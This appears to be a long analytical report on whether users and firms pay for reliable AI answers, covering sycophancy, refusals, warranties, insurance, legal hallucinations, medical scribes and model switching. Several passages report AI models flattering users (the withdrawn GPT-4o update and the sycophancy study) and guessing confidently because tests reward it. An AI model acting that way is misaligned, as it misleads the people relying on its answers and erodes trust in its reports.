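People's accounts of how they use sources don't reliably show how often they open them. In Kim and Liao's medical experiment, participants said they had relied on the linked pages for about two thirds of the questions, but they opened a link on only about a third. Some had apparently read only the titles. A developer could therefore gain trust by adding citations, even if nobody reads them.

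Putting the evidence on the screen may work better than linking to it. Three of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People agreed with these three answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Many people can spot an error that is in front of them, but most still agreed with the self-contradictory answers.

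### The appeal of flattery

Users may also rate an AI more highly for agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had people discuss personal conflicts with an AI that either took their side or didn't. Across two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the replies as higher in quality when the AI took their side, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Those replies also made them surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

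OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too eager to please. The company later said the update had done well in user tests before release.

Neither case measures what people would pay for accuracy. But a developer that uses ratings to decide what to improve may spend money on making answers agreeable instead of checking them, and its customers will seem to approve.

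### Would users abandon an AI that often says "I don't know"?

In September 2025, OpenAI researchers argued that language models make things up partly because of how developers test them. Most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that sometimes declines to answer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*.

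The researchers proposed telling the model in advance what a mistake will cost. In an example quoted by UNU, the United Nations University, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

**p − 3 × (1 − p)**

which is above zero only when p is more than 75%. A larger penalty raises the threshold. If a mistake cost 9 points, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

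Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, thinks ChatGPT would be ruined as a product if it said when it didn't know an answer. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, he supposes it would say "I don't know" to 30% of queries, which he considers a conservative estimate, and expects that people used to confident answers would leave. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports his argument that the change could also greatly increase costs, so AI companies have little financial reason to make it.

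An experiment from February 2026 supports him on how people feel about refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 Americans 18 questions with AI answers, some correct and some deliberately false. For four of the five groups, the AI declined to answer two or four of the questions, with or without a short reason.

People could partly tell which answers were false and rated them as less accurate, but still preferred them to a refusal. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was reportedly about 3.8 for correct answers and 3.0 for false ones. An unexplained refusal scored 1.2. Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when there were four refusals.

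A developer who wanted only to maximise these ratings would never let the model decline to answer, since even an answer certain to be false scores higher than the best refusal. At Xing's figure of 30%, replacing every false answer with a refusal would stop the AI from ever being wrong, but its average rating would fall from about 3.5 to 3.0.

The AI's refusals didn't make people trust its other answers more, either. Nahar and colleagues had thought that an AI that sometimes declines might seem more careful when it does answer, but participants rated its answers as no more accurate than those of an AI that never declined. The participants were right, because half of the answers the AI gave were false in every group. A real system that declined when unsure would be more accurate on the questions it did answer, and users who checked its answers might come to value that. The experiment lasted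 about 17 minutes and couldn't test whether they would.

The participants also had nothing to lose from a false answer. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes interviews with people who use an AI system for policy and development research, and they saw refusals differently. Most preferred an explicit "I don't know" to speculation when the stakes were high, and some treated it as a prompt to rephrase the question. One disagreed, and said that if it happened repeatedly, "I'm just going to go and use Google". These are the stated preferences of a few specialists, but they make sense under the decision rule, because a wrong figure in a government policy is far worse than having to search again.

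Xing also assumes that a model must either guess or decline to answer. It could instead give its best answer and mark the doubtful part, as the car-search tool did with little effect on its ratings, or offer to check. The gym member would probably be annoyed by "I don't know", but might well accept "probably 30 June, and I can confirm this in 90 seconds". Xing's point about cost applies to that offer too, but the check would run only when someone wanted it.

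Xing is probably right that a general-purpose chatbot would lose users if it flatly refused to answer 30% of questions. But the evidence comes from ratings, and these experiments didn't test whether people would keep using the chatbot.

### Who bears the loss when a promise fails?

If most people can't judge an answer and don't open its sources, a seller needs some other way to show that the answer is reliable. The main options differ in who loses money when the answer is wrong.

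| What the seller offers | What it tells the buyer | Who bears the loss from a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Published error rate | How the system did on a chosen test | The buyer |
| Independent certificate | That the system met a standard when tested | Usually the buyer |
| Warranty | That the seller will pay for errors | The seller, up to a limit |
| Insurance | That money is available to pay claims | The insurer, up to a limit |
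| Payment only for success | That a failure costs nothing extra | The seller loses its fee, the buyer bears the rest |
| Machine-checked proof | That the reasoning is valid | The buyer, if the proof is of the wrong statement |

Sellers can publish an error rate at little cost and easily make it flattering. A company selling the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy on single tries, or 86% when the models had to be right consistently. A buyer who wants to test the claim needs a fairly large sample. A service with an 8% error rate has about a one in twelve chance of making no more than one mistake in 50 answers, and one mistake is the expected number for a service with a 2% error rate.

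An independent certifier can spread the cost of a proper test over many buyers. If a person paid $40 an hour spends five minutes checking each of 1,000 answers, the test costs about $3,300. Few individuals would pay that, but split among 10,000 customers it comes to 33 cents each. The weak points are that the seller usually pays the certifier, and that the developer may replace the model soon after the test.

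With a warranty, the seller has a financial reason to check. In the worked example, checking uses 40 cents' worth of tokens and cuts the error rate from 8% to 2%. Suppose the seller promises to pay R dollars for each error, and customers discover and prove a share d of them. Skipping the check saves the seller 40 cents but leads to more claims, so checking is the cheaper choice when

**R > $0.40 / (0.06 × d)**

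If customers catch every error, any promised payment above $6.67 makes the check worthwhile. If they catch one in ten, the payment has to be above $67. If they never discover errors, no payment is large enough. Warranties therefore work best for errors that customers will discover anyway, such as a missed cancellation date, and worst for credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after use and where they most need the protection.

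A warranty also helps buyers tell sellers apart. If customers catch every error, promising to pay $100 per error costs a careful seller $2 per answer on average and a careless one $8. The careless seller can make the same promise, but only by charging more or losing money.

A guarantee may make customers less careful, since someone who will get her money back has less reason to read the contract herself. People with the most confusing contracts are also the most likely to buy the guarantee. Akerlof describes this second problem in health insurance for older people, where each rise in the premium drives away healthier customers and leaves the insurer with those who expect to need treatment. A seller can limit both problems by capping the payment or excluding some kinds of question, but each exclusion makes the guarantee less valuable to customers.

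Insurance is useful when the seller couldn't afford the claims itself. A start-up's promise to pay $10,000 for a mistake in a legal filing means little if a hundred customers claim at once. That could easily happen, because one fault in a model can affect every customer who uses it. The insurer has to judge the system's reliability, and it may do this better than buyers because it can demand test results and refuse cover. If it can't tell good systems from bad ones, it faces the same lemons problem as the buyers.

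Charging only for successful answers is a much weaker guarantee than a warranty. If a seller earns $1 for each successful answer, preventing six failures in a hundred brings in an extra 6 cents per answer, far less than the 40 cents that the check costs. The fee would have to exceed $6.67 before checking became profitable. A customer who loses $200 because of a wrong date owes no fee but still bears the loss.

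A machine-checked proof avoids most of these problems because buyers can run the checking program themselves instead of trusting the seller.

### Grades and badges in other markets

Buyers respond to quality labels in other markets, at least when the labels are simple and hard to miss. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores also improved.

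Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) traced this apparent drop to a salmonella outbreak in southern California before the grades began. Diners' response to a grade shows that they believe it, but not that it makes them safer.

Online quality badges can even attract untrustworthy sellers. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared websites that carried a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with websites that didn't. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. TRUSTe did little to check its applicants, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. An AI certificate that any developer could get by filling in forms would probably attract dubious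 developers too.

eBay gives a badge to sellers with good records, and later promised refunds to buyers whose goods didn't arrive or weren't as described. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) found that the refund promise reduced the extra price that badged sellers could charge. Buyers had less reason to pay for a trusted seller once eBay covered the risk. More of the bad sellers left, and the paper estimates that the total benefit to buyers and sellers rose by 2.9%.

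The eBay result suggests that if a platform or an insurer covers errors by every AI developer, customers may be better off, but the most careful developer may lose part of the premium it earns from its reputation for reliability. The result also shows that a guarantee can improve a market without making customers pay more for the guaranteed product.

A refund for a missing parcel is easy to administer because the buyer knows the parcel is missing. An AI answer is more like a restaurant meal, since diners can't see the kitchen and often can't tell which meal made them ill. Public inspectors checked the restaurants, and the law made every restaurant display its grade. AI users rarely open links, so a developer who wants them to notice a grade would probably have to put it next to the answer.

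### Guarantees on sale for AI

Several kinds of protection against AI errors have gone on sale. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered insurance for AI performance, called aiSure, since 2018. A developer can promise its customers a certain level of accuracy, and Munich Re helps pay if the system falls short.

In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy, designed by a start-up called Armilla, that covers companies against losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla's chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. The customer would still bear the cost of the original 5% of errors. The same year, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched with a plan to combine a safety standard, audits against it and insurance for AI agents. Unlike TRUSTe, a firm that both certifies and insures a system could lose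 money if the system fails.

Other insurers have instead moved to exclude AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer that uses them won't pay for losses from generative AI under a business's general liability policy. The exclusions may increase demand for specialist cover, but they also suggest that some insurers don't think they can price the risk.

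Certificates are common too, but many cover a company's procedures rather than its answers. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI responsibly. To qualify, a company needs processes for identifying and handling risks. The certificate doesn't include an error rate, so the gym member can't use it to judge how far to trust a date.

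Someone thought these products would sell, but their existence doesn't show that customers pay more for an insured or certified answer. A developer might buy insurance to protect itself from lawsuits, or because a large client requires it, and still charge the same as an uninsured competitor. Most of this insurance protects the business that uses the AI, so a person who receives a wrong answer may get nothing unless that business owes her compensation.

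Stronger evidence would be a difference in price or sales between two services that are identical except that only one carries the guarantee. Sales figures for the policies would be weaker evidence, but still useful if they came with data on how many customers renewed and how much the insurers paid out. A policy that never pays out may mean that the AI rarely makes errors, that nobody discovers them, or that the conditions are too strict.

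Vendors have adopted payment for results more widely, especially in customer support. Intercom introduced its Fin agent at 99 cents per resolved conversation, and its competitor Zendesk announced pricing based on results in 2024. Businesses like this arrangement because it makes costs easier to predict and to compare with the wages of human agents, which has little to do with accuracy.

It also depends on who decides what counts as a success. Intercom's count includes customers who stopped replying, and some of them may have believed a wrong answer. A business that wanted to pay only for correct answers could have someone review a random sample of conversations and deduct the failures from the bill. But Intercom charges 99 cents a conversation, and five minutes of a reviewer's time costs more than three times that, so the business could afford to check only a small share of them.

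## In which kinds of work do buyers pay for reliability?

The prices that OpenRouter's customers paid in late 2025 weren't closely related to the stakes of the work. People often say that a law firm or a hospital will pay for checked answers and that someone settling a casual argument won't. The decision rule seems to support this, since a check is worth more when an error would cause a larger loss, but the rule includes only the buyer's own losses.

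### Why are lawyers' tokens so cheap?

Demirer and colleagues sorted a month of OpenRouter traffic by type of work. Programmers used the most capable models, which scored an average of 0.51 on the Artificial Analysis index. Science came next at 0.47, while trivia (0.37) and translation (0.32) came last. These scores fit the usual claim, but the prices don't. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation, compared with $0.16 for legal work and $0.17 for translation.

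Demirer and colleagues call search engine optimisation a "high-stakes" domain. A shop can lose money when its page falls in the search rankings, but few people would consider that worse than losing a lawsuit. Aubakirova and colleagues also found that legal work was cheap, and grouped it with trivia and translation as tasks that may be "solved" or commoditised. Health, finance and academic work cost more than the median of $0.73 per million tokens. They attribute the higher cost to a need for accuracy, which ought to apply to law too.

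The category labels are part of the problem. OpenRouter labels a sample of about 0.25% of prompts, using software that reads at most the first 1,000 characters of each. About 43% of the "legal" tokens fell under "Government/Other", which could include summaries of council minutes. 80% of the "science" tokens were about machine learning and AI, so the score of 0.47 mostly reflects which models people use to ask about AI.

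Law firms and hospitals are also largely missing from this market of app developers. They tend to buy finished software, and the companies that make it can buy directly from model developers. Aubakirova and colleagues say their data leave out enterprise use of this kind.

Even for the customers it covers, the token-price data doesn't show how much a buyer pays per answer. A developer who runs a cheap model five times and compares the results has paid for checking, but still appears in the data as a buyer of cheap tokens.

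Specialist software can cost far more than the tokens it uses. According to Costbench's *All CoCounsel by Thomson Reuters Plans & Pricing*, CoCounsel Legal, an AI assistant for lawyers, cost $784 per user per month in November 2026 on a one-year contract. At OpenRouter's average price for legal work, $784 would pay for a model to read 4.9 billion tokens, or more than 80,000 long contracts. Much of the subscription price is for content, because it includes Westlaw, a large database of court decisions. *CoCounsel Pricing*, published by the competitor Spellbook, puts the assistant without Westlaw's content at about $1,464 a month for five lawyers, or $293 each, which is still far more than the tokens are likely to cost.

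### Law: paying for sources

Courts provide an unusually good public record of AI errors, because opposing parties have a reason to look for them and judges write down what they find. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. It was 1,398 by early May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, according to Vaquill, a legal software company. The database grew by about five decisions a day in both periods.

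Penalties are usually smaller than the headlines suggest. As of May, the database held 40 American decisions dated between 23 April and 6 May 2026, 15 of which involved lawyers in private practice or similar roles. It lists monetary penalties for seven of those 15, ranging from $1,000 to $17,200, with a median of $2,500. Some lawyers have had to pay much more. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that a disciplined Canadian lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who ended a case over false citations and then ordered the lawyer who filed them to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

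Fines don't measure the harm to the client. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains how it caught errors in a brief by a lawyer whom the state was paying to represent a man appealing his sentence. The brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". It quoted real authorities, but three of the quotations appeared nowhere in them, and it said that a decision upholding a longer sentence had reversed one. The lawyer had worked on the draft for six hours without noticing the errors. He lost his fee for the appeal, the court removed him and referred him for possible discipline, and his client had to wait for a new lawyer to start again.

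Software that checked only whether each cited case existed would have passed that brief. To catch the problems, it would also have had to find the quoted words in the decision and judge whether the decision supported the argument.

Companies that sell legal AI used to promise more than they could deliver. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* found that LexisNexis published a post in 2024 about its "hallucination-free" citations and later changed the title to say "trustworthy". A lawyer who told a court he had relied on the original promise still paid a $3,500 fine. Several other companies now tell customers to "trust but verify".

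*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, tested such promises with more than 200 legal questions. Westlaw's research assistant answered 42% of them accurately and made things up nearly twice as often as the other legal products. Another Thomson Reuters product gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The specialist tools made invented or unsupported claims in 17% to 33% of their answers. LLRX rightly calls these figures outdated.

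Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a newer test, put 200 American legal research questions to three legal products and ChatGPT. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who had written them. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored 6 points higher on sources. All four scored higher overall than a group of practising lawyers working without generative AI, who scored 69%.

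That result doesn't cover the market leaders, which were all absent according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication. The test therefore can't show whether CoCounsel is much more accurate than ChatGPT. Among the products that took part, a law firm that chose the specialist tool got better evidence for its answers but hardly any extra accuracy.

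Firms do pay for it. Harvey, another legal AI company, announced in August 2025 that its yearly revenue had passed $100 million. Vaquill, which sells a rival product, puts Harvey's price at $1,200 to $2,000 or more per user per month. In a 2024 American Bar Association survey, 30% of lawyers said their firm used AI, up from 11% a year earlier.

Most lawyers caught filing AI errors in court work for small firms. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. She suggests that lawyers in small offices are short of time and support staff. Large firms usually have junior staff who check citations before filing, so they may make just as many AI errors but catch more of them. Specialist tools don't prevent the problem, since of the 34 cases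 that named a tool, 18 involved ChatGPT but six involved Westlaw's specialist tools.

### What are twenty minutes of a lawyer's time worth?

A lawyer has to check a brief whatever tool produced it, so a tool can shorten that work but not eliminate it. The Sixth Circuit says the duty to verify applies to every citation, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule requiring verification that authorities cited in filings exist and are cited accurately.

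Suppose a lawyer has to check 30 citations in a brief. Looking each one up takes a minute, so the job takes half an hour. A tool that finds the relevant passage and places it beside the sentence that relies on it cuts the time to 20 seconds per citation. She still checks all 30, but finishes in 10 minutes. If her time is worth $300 an hour, the tool has saved $100.

If the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 150 for each citation, the whole job costs 66 cents at Fable 5.2's rates, and the saving is worth about 150 times that. At $784 a month, CoCounsel would pay for itself with eight such briefs, and the $293 assistant would with three.

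This doesn't count the value of any errors prevented. The penalty averaged about $2,200 across the 15 lawyers in the two weeks of decisions above, including those who paid nothing. Avoiding it would be worth more than the time saved only if at least one unchecked brief in 22 led to a sanction. A damaged reputation could cost the lawyer far more than the fine. But the time saved is already worth more than the tool's price, so the case for buying it doesn't depend on how much the lawyer fears a sanction.

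If the firm charges a fixed fee, it keeps the $100. If it charges by the hour, the client's bill falls by $100 while the firm still pays for the software, so the firm gains only if the lawyer fills the 20 minutes with other paid work. Two firms with the same stakes and error rates could therefore reasonably make different decisions about buying the software because they bill differently.

### Medicine: a second reader and a free search engine

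AI now drafts many doctors' notes by listening to the appointment. In *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs for Medical Text Summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors examine 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. About 1.5% contained something the consultation didn't support, and 44% of those errors could have affected the patient's care if left uncorrected. If errors were spread at random, about a third of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. The researchers worked with a company that makes this kind of software, and newer models probably do better.

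The doctor is supposed to read the note before signing it. If she misses an error, the patient bears most of the harm, and Zellinger and Thomson's $333 malpractice estimate doesn't include that harm.

Hospitals and clinics have bought AI scribes in large numbers, though apparently not for their accuracy. At the Permanente Medical Group in California, more than 7,000 doctors used one for about 2.5 million appointments in a little over a year. The group estimated that this saved over 15,000 hours, which works out to about 22 seconds per appointment. Doctors said they could focus more on the patient. A hospital that buys scribes to save time would have little reason to pay for a check that added a minute of reading to each appointment.

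Breast cancer screening is different because health services already pay for a second opinion. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) assigned 80,033 women either to that procedure or to one in which AI scored each image and only the riskiest images went to two radiologists. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the other group. The software isn't a language model, but the economics are the same. A health service can pay for the AI with what it saves on radiologists, and the check can be slow because nobody is waiting in the room for the result.

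Doctors also use OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions with references to medical journals and is free to them because advertisers pay for it. In July 2025 the company said that more than 40% of American doctors used it every day. A doctor deciding on a drug dose has about as much at stake as any AI user, but a survey of doctors' spending would put her willingness to pay for sourced answers at zero.

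### Software: checks that run while the developer works

Many programmers use AI without trusting it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output and 33% trusted it. They can use tools they distrust because code usually goes through tests and a colleague's review before anyone relies on it.

AI-written code often contains flaws for those checks to catch. In 2025, the security company Veracode gave 80 programming tasks to more than 100 models, and 45% of the results contained a known type of security flaw. Veracode had chosen tasks in which such flaws were possible, so the rate for ordinary code would be lower, and the models are now old. Ordinary tests can miss these flaws because a program can work as intended and still be open to attack.

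CodeRabbit charged about $24 per developer per month for AI code review in 2025, while Anthropic's Code Review costs around $20 for each proposed change. If a developer's time costs $40 an hour, Anthropic's review has to save half an hour of it, or prevent an error that would cost as much. That is plausible for a large change but unlikely for a corrected typo. The 20-minute wait matters little, because a proposed change often sits for hours before a colleague looks at it.

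The human review that AI might replace was often superficial. When Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, it said that 16% of its own code changes had previously received substantive comments, and that 54% now did. A firm in that position is paying to catch errors that used to get through. It can't expect to save much on reviewers, because they weren't spending much time on review.

How much those errors cost the firm that made them depends on its contracts. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which did not involve AI, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, but CrowdStrike said its contract capped its liability to Delta in the single-digit millions. A software company with such a contract has far less reason to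 pay for checking than its customers would like, although a failure on that scale also loses it business.

### Customer service: cheap answers and small losses

A support agent has to answer while the customer waits, and a wrong answer usually hurts the customer more than the company. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 98% of simulated support tasks for a telephone company, 86% for a retailer and 70% for an airline. Current models are better, but accuracy varied so much by industry that a single figure for "customer service" probably wouldn't help a buyer much.

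In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a grieving passenger C$812, or about US$600, because its chatbot had told him he could claim a discount after his flight, which was against the airline's rules. If the 12-cent source check reliably caught this kind of error, it would pay for itself by preventing one such award in every 5,000 conversations. But very few customers take a company to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. If one in 50 did, the check would have to prevent one such error in every 100 conversations to break even.

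The check is also expensive compared with the product, since twelve cents is about an eighth of the 99 cents Intercom charges for a resolved conversation. It would also replace little human checking, because call-centre managers typically review only a small sample of conversations.

Companies may still find that they have cut costs too far. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025, its chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. The company began recruiting people again that year so that customers could always reach a human, even though human support is slower and more expensive than any of the automatic checks.

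### Mathematics: certainty that nobody was paying for

Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof line by line, but for a long time they hardly did, even though they might seem the keenest buyers of reliability. When Thomas Hales submitted a proof in 1998 that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible, a team of referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form that a computer could check, which took until 2014.

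Most mathematicians wouldn't have done the same. Journals don't normally pay referees, so replacing them with a machine saves no one any money, and an error in pure mathematics rarely does its author much harm. Formal proofs are now cheaper to produce because AI does most of the writing, which was the expensive part, and the Lean program that checks them is free.

Chip makers have paid for mathematical proof since the 1990s. In 1994, a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. Most users would never have noticed, but Intel offered to replace the chips and took a $475 million charge. It then invested heavily in proving that the arithmetic in its designs was correct. Intel had reason to do so, because it had paid for the error, was already spending a great deal on testing, and could let a proof run for days before production started.

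### What matters besides the stakes

Intel's position was unusually favourable to checking. In the table, each kind of work differs from Intel's in at least one way.

| Work | Who bears most of the loss | Paid checking that a tool could replace | Can the check run in the background? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The manufacturer | Months of testing | Yes |
| Legal filings | The lawyer and the client | Hours of looking up citations | Usually |
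| Reading mammograms | The patient | A second radiologist | Yes |
| Doctors' notes | The patient | A quick reread by the doctor | Only until she signs |
| Code changes | The firm and its customers | A colleague's review | Yes |
| Customer service | Mostly the customer | Very little | Rarely |

Replacing paid work seems to be the most dependable of these reasons to buy. A health service pays its radiologists but bears little of the loss when one misses a tumour. Savings on wages also appear in next month's accounts, while the savings from avoided errors are hard to see. This judgement rests on a handful of cases, and the products' prices cover much more than checking. A vendor could test it by offering the same tool to similar firms, advertising fewer errors to some and less checking to others, and comparing how many in each group buy.

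The person who pays for the assistant and the person who bears the loss from its errors can also be different people in the same firm. Suppose an IT department saves $100 a month per employee by choosing a cheaper assistant with weaker checks, and each employee then spends ten more minutes a day correcting it. Over 20 working days, that adds up to 3 hours and 20 minutes, or $133 at $40 an hour. The firm loses a net $33 a month per employee, but the IT department has met its savings target, and the lost time doesn't appear in anyone's budget.

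Colleagues can also pass the work of checking to each other. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,150 American office workers, 40% of whom had received AI-written work in the past month that looked finished but wasn't. Recipients said each case took nearly two hours to deal with. People are probably poor at estimating this, and one of the organisations behind the survey sells workplace coaching. Still, the sender saves time by skipping the check and the recipient loses it, so the sender's view of whether checking is worthwhile will be wrong for the firm as a whole.

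### High stakes and a free chatbot

Many people use a free, fast chatbot even when they have a lot to lose. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health care, and that such questions made up over 5% of all messages. These questions range from trivial matters to serious symptoms such as chest pain.

People without a lawyer now account for most of the known American court cases involving invented citations. Pfefferkorn counted 160 such cases alongside her 114 involving lawyers, and they made up 24 of the 40 in the two weeks of decisions from spring 2026. None of the 24 had to pay a penalty. Most got a warning, but one had a motion struck out and another lost the right to argue certain points, which may have mattered more than a fine.

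Money questions have the same problem. In 2025 Which?, a British consumer organisation, tested six AI tools on 40 questions about subjects such as finance, law and health. ChatGPT scored 64%. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot were both asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in a tax-free savings account. Neither pointed out that the real allowance was £20,000, so someone who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules.

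These people may still think accuracy is worth paying for. Pfefferkorn points out that most Americans can't afford a lawyer, so for many of them the alternative to a free chatbot is no advice at all, and even an unreliable answer may be better than that. A tenant facing eviction may have more at stake than a company disputing an invoice, but the company can pay $784 a month. Other people don't know that the answer might be wrong, so they see no reason to pay for a check.

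A developer that sells checking only to professionals will therefore miss a large share of the high-stakes questions. It could instead choose which answers to check based on the question, so that a free user gets a fast answer about football and a checked one about medication. The software would have to recognise which questions are serious. If 40 million people a day each asked one health question and the 12-cent source check ran on every answer, the bill would be $4.8 million a day, or about $1.75 billion a year. A smaller model could run the check for much less, and checking only the riskiest fifth of answers would cut the cost by 80%. Because free users pay no subscription, advertisers, paying customers or the developer would have to cover the bill.

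## Do customers leave after errors, and where do they go?

A developer that pays to check its chatbot's answers can still profit if the checks stop customers from leaving. Suppose a chatbot costs $20 a month and 4% of its subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays for 25 months and pays $500. If checking cut cancellations to 3% a month, the average stay would rise to 33 months and bring in another $167. Running the 12-cent source check on 100 answers a month would cost $400 over those 33 months, far more than the extra $167, but checking only the riskiest fifth of answers would cost $80.

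The drop from 4% to 3% is an assumption, though. For it to happen, customers would have to notice errors, blame the developer and believe that a rival makes fewer.

### Fast turnover and single-model firms

In December 2025, ten models handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens. Demirer and colleagues found that the same ten had handled about 30% in September and none in February, before any of them had been released. But on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, slightly more than half of business customers used a single model in a given month in mid-2025, and most of the others did over 90% of their work on one.

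Both can be true because a firm can use one model at a time and replace it often. If 100 firms use the same model and all upgrade when the next version comes out, each looks loyal in any given month, but the old model's share falls to zero. In 2025, the most popular model among programmers using OpenRouter changed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then 4, then 4.5, all made by Anthropic.

New customers also change models' market shares, even when nobody switches. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) shows that OpenRouter's traffic grew from about 50 billion tokens a day in January 2025 to over 250 billion in April. If every January customer had kept using the same model at the same rate, their usage would still have fallen to about a fifth of the total.

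The lead also passed between developers. Anthropic had up to half of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025, Google had just over 40% by mid-year, and xAI's share grew quickly from late August.

The Azure figures are weaker evidence of loyalty to a developer. Economists use *multi-homing* to mean using several competing suppliers at once, but the Azure data count models instead of suppliers. Almost all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI. A firm would count as multi-homing if it used two sizes of GPT-4o, but not if it used one OpenAI model on Azure and bought Claude from Amazon.

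Fradkin found that four popular apps each used a mix of models. In the coding apps Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used most, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The mix could mean that programmers switch between models during the day, or that each has a favourite. Claude's lead is hard to explain by price or measured accuracy, since it cost $3 per million input tokens against Gemini's $1.25 and scored 60% on a coding test against Gemini's 73%. Fradkin suggests that the test may have missed something programmers valued, or that their tools may have worked better with Claude.

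### Which models lose users to a new one?

Demirer and colleagues tracked the most popular models for about 20 days before and after several launches.

| New model | What happened to existing models |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much use as the new model gained |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 lost about as much as the new model gained, but kept many users |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No visible loss, and total use grew |
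| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 stopped growing, with no sharp break at the launch |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | No visible loss, although the new model took a large share within a week |
| GPT-4o (on Azure) | The two most popular models quickly lost customers |

The clearest losses were to a newer model from the same developer. Anthropic's launches had little visible effect on its rivals, and xAI's Grok gained its share mostly from additional use, helped by being free in some coding apps. These before-and-after comparisons of total traffic could miss customers moving in opposite directions, and they can't show whether a rival would have grown faster without the launch.

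A 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures found a similar pattern. Of about 150 technical managers, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier in the past year, 23% had changed nothing and 11% had changed supplier. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, and the survey ranked Anthropic first in the business market, so the figures need support from sources with less at stake.

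User retention for individual models is low. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the people who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, or Claude 4 Sonnet in May, were still active five months later. Later groups left faster. Aubakirova and colleagues think the early users had a problem that no previous model could solve, and built their systems around the first model that could. Early users may also be more enthusiastic. The study tracks each model separately, so a customer who moved from Claude 4 to Claude 4.5 may count as lost.

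Some DeepSeek users left and came back a few months later. Aubakirova and colleagues infer that they had tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their work. If so, some users who leave are only trying out other models, and a developer that loses a customer after a bad week may win them back.

### How many businesses cancel?

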